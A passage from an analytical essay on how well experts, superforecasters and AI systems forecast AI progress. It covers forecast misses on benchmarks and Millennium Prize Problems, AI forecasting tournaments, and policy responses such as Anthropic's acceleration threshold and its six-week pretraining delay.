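Most of the panel's questions have no answer yet, but AI has already overtaken some of the forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. One reader commented that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The forecast was still far too low, but with so few problems, each one changes the score by nearly 7 points.

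In a later survey, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that any model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If this measure has doubled every 3.6 months, as METR later estimated for its main time horizon, it would have passed eight hours in about October 2026.

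Experts in the same survey also forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as a system that can do at least 90 percent of the tasks in every desk-based occupation better than a highly skilled professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. These answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and an even chance only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it shows that "AGI by 2050" overstates how soon the panel expects it.

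Experts had nonetheless come to expect AI to have a slightly larger effect on society. On a ten-point scale of a technology's effect, where 8 means something like electricity, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### A vote share is not a probability

The panel's most widely quoted result came from a question about three scenarios for 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels and shortens years of research to weeks or days. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance that the world would most resemble this scenario. But the question was what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

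The two numbers can be very different. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 15 percent of them to choose it anyway. The expected vote share is

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15 = 22.5 percent

This expert would give nearly the same answer as the panel's average while believing that rapid progress was less than half as likely as the paper reported. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule, since the expected share, 22.5 percent, minimizes the expected squared error, while the median, 15 percent, minimizes the expected absolute error.

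After readers pointed out the problem, the institute changed its wording to say that experts expected 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking about votes, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without an agreed way to decide whether it happened. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but the answers are still not probabilities. Some respondents may also have thought the question was about probability, so it is unclear what the average measures.

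Readers also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, and AI that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person about eight hours. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose it. AI can also exceed one part of a scenario while falling short of another. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by late 2026 that was no longer true in mathematics, regardless of what household robots could do.

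### A famous problem solved early

In mid-2025 the panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, six of which were then unsolved. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance of this happening by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent, and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

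AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems within about a year and a half. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents an AI-generated proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, that he found with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

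These results are compatible with the 60 percent forecast, but they would also be compatible with a forecast of 30 or 90 percent. The timing is more informative, because the median expert gave only about a 20 percent chance by the end of 2030. If the chance was the same every month, that implies about 5 percent by the autumn of 2026.

The question's resolution rules make even that comparison uncertain. The question is resolved by a report from the Clay Institute, which the superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he therefore gave a 2 percent chance for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. Any proof published after 2025 would miss the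 2027 deadline, so his 2 percent forecast will probably receive a nearly perfect Brier score, even though AI had solved two of the problems more than a year before that deadline. If the other panellists had also allowed for the two-year wait, their 20 percent forecast for 2030 would imply about an 8 percent chance of a proof by the autumn of 2026, instead of 5 percent.

How far an outcome should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was on each competing view. Suppose the early solution had a 5 percent chance on one view of AI progress and a 50 percent chance on a rival view. Someone who had put 20 percent on the rival view should now put about 71 percent on it, because the outcome was ten times as likely on that view. This holds only if the rival view's high probability was given in advance, and not if someone adjusted the view after the news.

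People are also probably discussing this forecast, and not another, because the result was so surprising. The panel answered 18 questions in its first three waves. If each had a 5 percent chance of a surprise this large, and the surprises were independent, there would be about a 60 percent chance of at least one. A related objection is that AI might be solving famous problems that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out in advance as a sign of dangerously capable AI. That makes the proof stronger evidence about AI's ability, but the panel's forecast is still a single case.

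Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis itself were less accurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Their forecasts were moving in the right direction, but much too slowly. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters seldom update their entries, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

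Nor was there a lack of warning. On 12 August Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, reported that Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the hypothesis. On 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems, including one on a weaker version of it. The proof still came as a huge surprise, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

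People with inside information were surprised too. OpenAI set its unreleased model to work on all six problems on 1 September, and it solved the one on fluids in about 88 hours. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." If secrecy were the main obstacle to forecasting, Brown and his colleagues should have predicted this result. One remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers may not know what a new model can do until they try it.

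After the Riemann proof, a betting market on whether anyone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in a week. P versus NP is the problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For the rise to be justified, the news of the Riemann proof would have to be at least 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be resolved before 2028 as if it won't. Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction, though he also thought the earlier price was too low.

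### Bias and scatter

Forecasts can go wrong in two ways, and only one of them is a sign that foresight is eroding. If a forecaster's estimates are always about 20 percent too low, anyone can fix them by multiplying by 1.25. This steady error is called bias. If half of the estimates are 40 percent too high and half are 40 percent too low, the average error is zero and no single correction helps. For a set of forecasts,

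average squared error = bias² + scatter²

where bias is the average error and scatter is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. If predictability is eroding, scatter should grow over the years for forecasts made equally far ahead. A bias can be large without any erosion.

By a rough calculation, actual gains on the five tests in the AI Digest survey averaged 1.15 times the predicted gains. This is a geometric mean, which counts a gain twice as large as predicted the same as one half as large. Individual results typically differed from that average by a factor of about 1.35. With only five tests, the underestimate could easily be due to chance, and correcting it would improve the forecasts only slightly. Most of the error came from not knowing which tests would improve fastest.

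The broader panels have a clearer bias toward underestimating progress. Specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI on all four of the tournament's headline measures in 2022. The expert panel also underestimated it on programming and mathematics in 2025, and probably on time horizons in 2026. The scenario in *AI 2027* overestimated progress. Correcting a forecast for bias therefore requires knowing which group made it.

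| Forecasts | How far ahead | Typical error about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Up to three years | Too slow on all four headline measures |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | One year | Mixed on tests, too low on revenue |
| *AI 2027*, on 2025 | Under a year | Too fast on most measures |
| Expert panel, 2025–26 | Months to five years | Too slow on the questions that AI has overtaken |

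The last row is biased toward underestimates because AI can exceed a forecast for 2030 at any time, but nobody can show that such a forecast was too high until 2030. Early results from a long-running panel will therefore contain a larger share of underestimates than the final record.

When progress accelerates, forecasts can fall further and further short. Suppose forecasters assume that some ability doubles every 7 months, when it really doubles every 3.6 months. After one year the true value is about 3 times their forecast, and after two years about 9 times. These forecasts are consistently too low, so forecasters can correct them by learning the new rate. But if the rate keeps changing, each correction is out of date by the time they apply it, and they may overshoot when progress slows. A real intelligence explosion could therefore also cause the gradual loss of foresight that the other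 view describes, well before any machine becomes superhuman.

The data so far show bias in particular groups and a good deal of scatter, but they do not show that scatter is growing. No two of these studies asked similar people the same questions, over the same forecasting horizon, in different years. Disagreement among experts cannot replace that comparison. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, but they measured this at only one point in time. The panel could eventually test whether scatter is growing by repeating its questions. If one-year forecasts made in 2030 have wider errors than those made in 2025, after correction for bias, then the ability to predict AI progress will have declined.

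### When the tests wear out

Such a comparison requires measures that keep their meaning for years, and AI tests rarely do. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of 500 faults in real software. Both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* predicted higher scores than models achieved. *AI 2027* expected scores to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. The AI Futures Project called this progress surprisingly slow.

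Part of the reason may be that some of the problems have no fair solution. Epoch AI cited estimates that between 5 and 10 percent of them were faulty, and calculated that the models it had tested had together solved 87 percent. Even a model that solved every problem any of them had solved would therefore have fallen short of the survey's forecast of 88 percent. If a tenth of the problems were impossible, the best model, which scored 80.9 percent, had solved about 90 percent of the rest. Epoch AI nonetheless doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall.

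In February 2026, OpenAI said that the programming test SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores without any gain in ability. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI examined also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. Because scores could be wrong in either direction, a missed forecast on this test is weak evidence about whether AI's programming ability grew more slowly than expected.

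Other forecasts cannot be scored because the measures they relied on no longer exist. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for persuasion, and the forecast was 40 percent, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

METR designed its time horizon to have no fixed ceiling, since people can always write longer tasks. But in the title of a November 2026 report, METR said that AI abilities "are getting harder to measure". On coding and optimisation, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Calibrating longer tasks also takes a lot of human time. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks lasting 27 hours would take 2,430 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and the tasks might become too easy for models within months.

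Each new test also interrupts the record, and a shorter record means a shorter horizon. With a yearly volatility of 0.30, the previous section's formula gives a horizon of 4.4 years from 20 years of data, but 2.4 years from two years of data. The horizon for AI forecasts could therefore shrink just because tests don't stay in use for long. Researchers could restore some of it by running old and new tests side by side long enough to connect their scales.

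Some quantities remain useful to forecast for much longer. The expert panel also forecasts how much AI will be used, and its median expert expects AI to consume 7 percent of American electricity in 2030 and people to use AI in 18 percent of working hours. Both measures have stable units and plenty of room to grow. However, they track how widely people use AI rather than how capable it is, and forecasters have little practice with them. Forecasters who were nearly right about advanced mathematics in 2025 were off by a factor of two on revenue, which is the same kind of measure.

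## Whether AI forecasters can restore foresight

AI could shorten prediction horizons by making the world change faster, but it could also lengthen them by forecasting better than people. Scott Alexander estimates in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that getting human superforecasters to study one question takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. An AI system answered one of his questions in five minutes for $8.

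If foresight is fading because people can't read and weigh all the relevant evidence in time, an AI forecaster that can will restore some of it. If it is fading because outcomes depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet, faster reading will help much less.

### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters are language models inside a program that makes them do research before they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a leading one, Cassi. Cassi splits a question into smaller ones, searches for information and filters out whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

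The forecasting website Metaculus publishes the instructions for its own, simpler bots. Each bot receives a summary of recent news. Before giving a percentage, it writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time.

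Many systems combine several estimates to reduce the effect of a bad one. If five runs give 4, 6, 7, 9 and 30 percent, the median is 7 percent, while the average is about 11. But adding forecasters helps only if they are good. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots nearly matched Metaculus's professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots did much worse.

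### Machines against superforecasters

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask about past events, but the model may have read about the outcome in training, or its search may find an article written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored slightly better than superforecasters on past questions, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. It concludes that nobody had yet tested such claims rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or luck.

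ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids leaks by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from prediction websites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Because entrants answer different questions, the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty, then converts them to a scale on which higher is better:

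Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50 percent every time scores 50.

In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated the trend and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. AI seems to have matched them a few months earlier. On 16 July 2026 the institute announced that several systems, including Cassi, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41 percent of the time. On market questions alone, Cassi ranked higher. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives the August scores as 76.6 for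 Cassi and 75.6 for superforecasters.

The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who made them once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have answers. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also warns that its comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

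Entrants also get a recent market price with each market question, which is in effect the crowd's forecast. Dominus examined 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted that price unchanged. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so Cassi and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, each added about five points.

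The institute's own baseline models, which lack the tools that other entrants may use, scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it. Few questions about technologies that nobody has built have a market price, so the lower score may better indicate how such models would do on them. A system with good search tools would probably do better.

Metaculus has bots and professionals answer the same new questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the scores below, zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals did better.

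| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

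In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind in August 2026. He notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that bots then held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

### What the expert panel expected

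In results published in February 2026, the expert panel from the previous section forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Less than five months later, the institute announced the statistical tie. The forecasts could still prove right, since they were for a win and not a tie, but the gap closed sooner than most of the panel probably expected.

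The institute's blog summary described superforecasters as "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that this left out the reasons in the full report. Some respondents expected an early AI win because of how the benchmark works. The human scores date from 2024, many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and enough AI systems enter that one could eventually beat the human scores by luck. A person can therefore forecast an early win while thinking it would mean little.

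Good Judgment is right that the dates are forecasts of a score, not of when AI will have better judgment. But the blog summary mentioned disagreement about the significance of such a win, and the superforecasters' reasons did not all support the same conclusion. One thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". The Metaculus results are also hard to attribute to luck, because Metaculus chooses its bot team on one set of questions and compares it with the professionals on another.

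### From next month's news to new inventions

Most of these results concern the near future. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, but most of the questions resolved so far had short deadlines. No one can score the first ten-year forecasts until 2034. Many questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100.

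For a longer-range forecast, which cost $8, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 percent, because more than 200 viruses cause colds, decades of vaccine research have failed and few people would use a daily nasal spray against a mild illness. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

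The agreement suggests that the machines reason much as a skilled person does. It is weak evidence that the answer is right, since all three could have relied on the same published sources and made the same mistake. FutureSearch's system also called the goal an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". One of the main things a forecaster for 2040 would need to know is whether AI will speed up medical research that much.

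AI forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI went on to solve two of the problems. Giving the status quo extra weight, as Metaculus instructs, suits most questions about the news, but forecasters who do so will tend to underestimate progress when it is accelerating.

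Governments also need to know how their own choices would change the future. They might ask how likely a dangerous technology is with and without restrictions on research into it. AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. History can't be rerun, so researchers at the institute are using the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

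A harder problem is that someone has to think of an invention before a forecaster can estimate its chances. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus also has multiple-choice and numeric ones. Good Judgment reports that when it tried using AI to write questions, the AI relied on data that did not exist and left unclear how the questions would be settled. No benchmark yet measures how well AI writes forecasting questions.

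AI could still search far more possibilities than people can, such as all 4.5 million three-way combinations in the earlier example of 300 technologies. But suppose that 100 of those combinations will matter and that the AI rejects 99 percent of the rest. It would still flag about 45,000 useless combinations, so all 100 important ones might be on its list without anyone knowing which they were.

In a fair test, people and AI systems would write short, sealed lists of the technologies they expect to matter most in five years. Judges who had not seen the lists would later name the technologies that did matter, then count how many each list contained. Every list would be the same length, so that no one could win by naming everything.

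Even an AI that interpreted the evidence perfectly could forecast only so far ahead. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. Forecasts from the earlier formula for technology costs have a similar limit. With a yearly volatility of 0.30 and two years of data, the formula gave a horizon of 2.4 years. An AI forecaster that worked out the underlying trend exactly would extend this to 5.3 years, but extending it further would require foreseeing the yearly surprises. If AI also doubled the volatility, the horizon would be only 1.3 years even with perfect knowledge of the trend, which is shorter than the original 2.4.

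### Who would see further

A private AI forecaster mainly benefits its owner. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Such trading gives the public some information, because a trader who buys at too low a price pushes the price up towards a better estimate. But the public can't see the reasoning behind the price, and prices exist only for questions people can bet on.

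For now, the public can get forecasts nearly as good as those of the specialised systems. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind them, and one bot with public code finished 11th out of 173 in Metaculus's spring tournament. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts and reasoning from three AI companies alongside forecasts from human experts.

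Inside information would still give AI developers an advantage. In the earlier example of secrecy, a developer could see four years ahead and an outsider only two. If AI forecasters halved everyone's starting error, both would see one year further, so the developer would still see two years further than the outsider. If the developer published its data instead, the outsider would gain two years rather than one.

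People would also have to believe the forecasts. Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres, and they gave estimates of 1 percent and 2.2 percent. People in his movement were putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope, because he thought the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. His doubt is reasonable, since AI specialists have sometimes forecast AI better than superforecasters have. But he admitted that he had rejected the systems' forecasts the first time they really challenged his worldview, and AI forecasters do not have a long enough record on such questions to show whether he was right to do so.

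## Which problem deserves more preparation

Governments face a larger version of Alexander's question about the treaty. They must decide how much to spend on dangers that forecasters consider unlikely or cannot forecast at all. The answer depends on how likely each danger is, how much harm it would do, how much warning people would get, and how much anyone can do about it now.

Priorities may depend more on how much people can do now than on the size of each danger. Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 20 percent chance and would do 100 units of harm, and a certain budget would reduce that harm by 5 percent. The money would then prevent 1 unit of harm on average. Suppose a loss of foresight has an 80 percent chance and would do only 10 units of harm, but the same budget would reduce it by 20 percent. That would prevent 1.6 units, so the smaller problem deserves the money. If better plans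 doubled the reduction for the explosion to 10 percent, the money would prevent 2 units, and the explosion would come first. Nobody knows the real numbers, but people who agree about both dangers can still disagree about priorities if they disagree about how much preparation would help.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a detailed case for preparing early. They argue that once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, it will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

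They show what that would be like by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

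The crisis is a doubtful example because its length depended on ships, letters and meetings, so faster invention alone would not have shortened it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that people and institutions would not speed up along with technology. In another version of the thought experiment, the century takes its usual hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People have to deal with the same number of new weapons and drugs, but have a tenth of the time to think about each.

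The estimate uses the same growth equation as the software loop, applied to technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75. For progress to become ten times as fast at once, research effort has to rise about 21.5-fold, since 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5. It then has to grow 40 percent a year for ten years to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year during that decade, or about ten-million-fold.

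The conservative scenario includes no software feedback loop. If that scenario is right, a century of progress could happen in a decade even if r is below 1 and the loop dies out. Someone who rejects Good's argument may therefore still have to prepare for much the same disruption.

The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption that thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring another tenfold increase in research effort, which still leaves a wide margin. But they also describe a model, based on a point by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers run out of useful work because many experiments must be done in sequence. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year. That is only a little more than the tenfold speed-up they need, and they concede that their case is no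 longer clear if ideas also get harder to find. The same increase in effort therefore produces over three centuries of progress in one model and perhaps less than one century in the model with sequential experiments.

The prediction of a century of progress in a decade also depends on AI reaching parity with human researchers, which its proponents consider likely within two decades, and on nobody agreeing to slow down. Someone who gives parity a 60 percent chance, and such rapid progress a 60 percent chance if parity arrives, should give the two together a 36 percent chance. Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they hold different views of history, not because they disagree about the technology. If so, more technical evidence may not bring their estimates closer, and governments will have to plan without an agreed figure.

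The possible harms are severe and hard to reverse, and include a takeover by AI, a takeover by whoever controls it, and new weapons such as drone swarms and engineered diseases. Some people who expect superintelligence think that only AI takeover really matters, because a well-behaved superintelligence could deal with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some of the dangers will arrive before superintelligence does, and that some solutions will stop being available. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will hold it.

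Their proposals differ in how much they depend on an explosion happening.

| Proposal | Likely value without an explosion |
|---|---|
| Build and test AI tools for advice, negotiation and forecasting | High, because governments could use them now |
| Remove obstacles to using advanced AI in government | High where the obstacles serve little purpose |
| Spread data centres and chip supply among democratic countries | Moderate, as insurance against war or blackmail |
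| Work out the rights of digital beings | Uncertain, because such beings may never exist |
| Write property law for resources in space | Low for many years |

The proposals at the top of the table would also help with a loss of foresight, so a government can start on them before deciding which problem is worse.

### When slow institutions help

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) base their case for resilience on a different expectation about society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by AI's abilities. They favour many kinds of defence, and call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier took a similar view of AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*,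 where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument concerns the pace of social change, not how far ahead people can see. They do not rank a loss of foresight above an intelligence explosion, and their argument could count against the erosion view. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a new tool, forecasters can watch it spread and predict its effects before most hospitals have it.

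They also don't dismiss an intelligence explosion. They are founding a research organisation, STABL, that will repeatedly test whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of an explosion. AI failed to do so in their first tests, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents produced.

AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years and remain a bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues object to ending the discussion there, and ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could speed up testing. As an example of delay caused by fixed schedules, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

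MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Kapoor and colleagues that institutions are slow. Kapoor and colleagues think this slows the transformation, while MacAskill and Moorhouse think people will therefore make decisions too slowly as technology advances rapidly. Which effect matters more depends on whether a technology needs permission. A drug cannot reach patients until a regulator approves it, so a slow regulator delays the drug. A criminal needs no approval to attack a computer network, and a company needs little to use AI in its own research, so a slow government just responds late. Slow institutions may therefore hold back many of AI's benefits more than its dangers.

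Resilience requires less foresight than most other defences. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers can survive a cyberattack, a faulty update or a power cut, and its managers do not need to predict which will happen. But resilience works only against harm that people can recover from. Backup systems would do little against a group that had taken permanent control of a government.

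### Acting before the evidence arrives

Governments learn of a technology's harms only as it becomes hard to change, which makes it difficult to choose when to act. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. Suppose a technology's harms appear after five years, and people come to depend on it after eight. Governments then have three years to fix the harms they know about. If the technology spreads twice as fast, people depend on it after four years, a year before the harms appear, and governments have no such period.

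Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct easily if they turn out badly. Another approach is to act on a forecast, as Anthropic did in November 2026. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when AI models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two, and automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. The company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting that pace.

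On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company explained that it had relied on its expectations for later models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on the observed performance of its existing models. Test scores could prove an acceleration only after the research that caused it. On 2 November, Anthropic had admitted to investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

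METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low. If a company with complete data may recognise an acceleration months late, governments cannot count on much warning.

The drawback of acting on expectations is that outsiders can't check them. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. A company could therefore expect whatever suits it. Declaring the threshold met invites closer scrutiny, but news that progress is about to speed up may also attract investors.

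How confident a company must be in a forecast depends on the precaution it is considering. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 5 percent. If the precaution costs $10 million, the chance must be above 50 percent. A company can reasonably start keeping better records on the basis of a weak forecast, but it should require stronger evidence before halting all research.

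Most of the measures Anthropic plans to take at the threshold are the less demanding ones. They include recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for threats from staff and from AI systems, and doing more security research. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### What a six-week delay achieves

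Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on 30 November, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No safety incident prompted the delay.

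The AI Futures Project put the announcement into its forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company will start training with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

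Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since a company may give up much of its lead and hardly change the date when somebody builds a dangerous system. The figure of two to three days also doesn't measure what Amodei said the delay was for. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date.

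Waiting before using each new model for research would slow progress more than a single delay, because it interrupts the feedback loop each time a better model could speed up research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to it throughout a takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation, the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

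These estimates come from modeling events that nobody has seen, and Lifland calls the figures for the longer wait highly uncertain. The estimates are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. If the model is wrong about the general pace of progress, all its dates will be wrong, but a repeated wait may still have a larger effect than a single late training run.

The delay needed depends on how long safety research will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, preparation has to start long before an intelligence explosion looks close, because the negotiations alone could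 take years.

### A rule that takes three years to write

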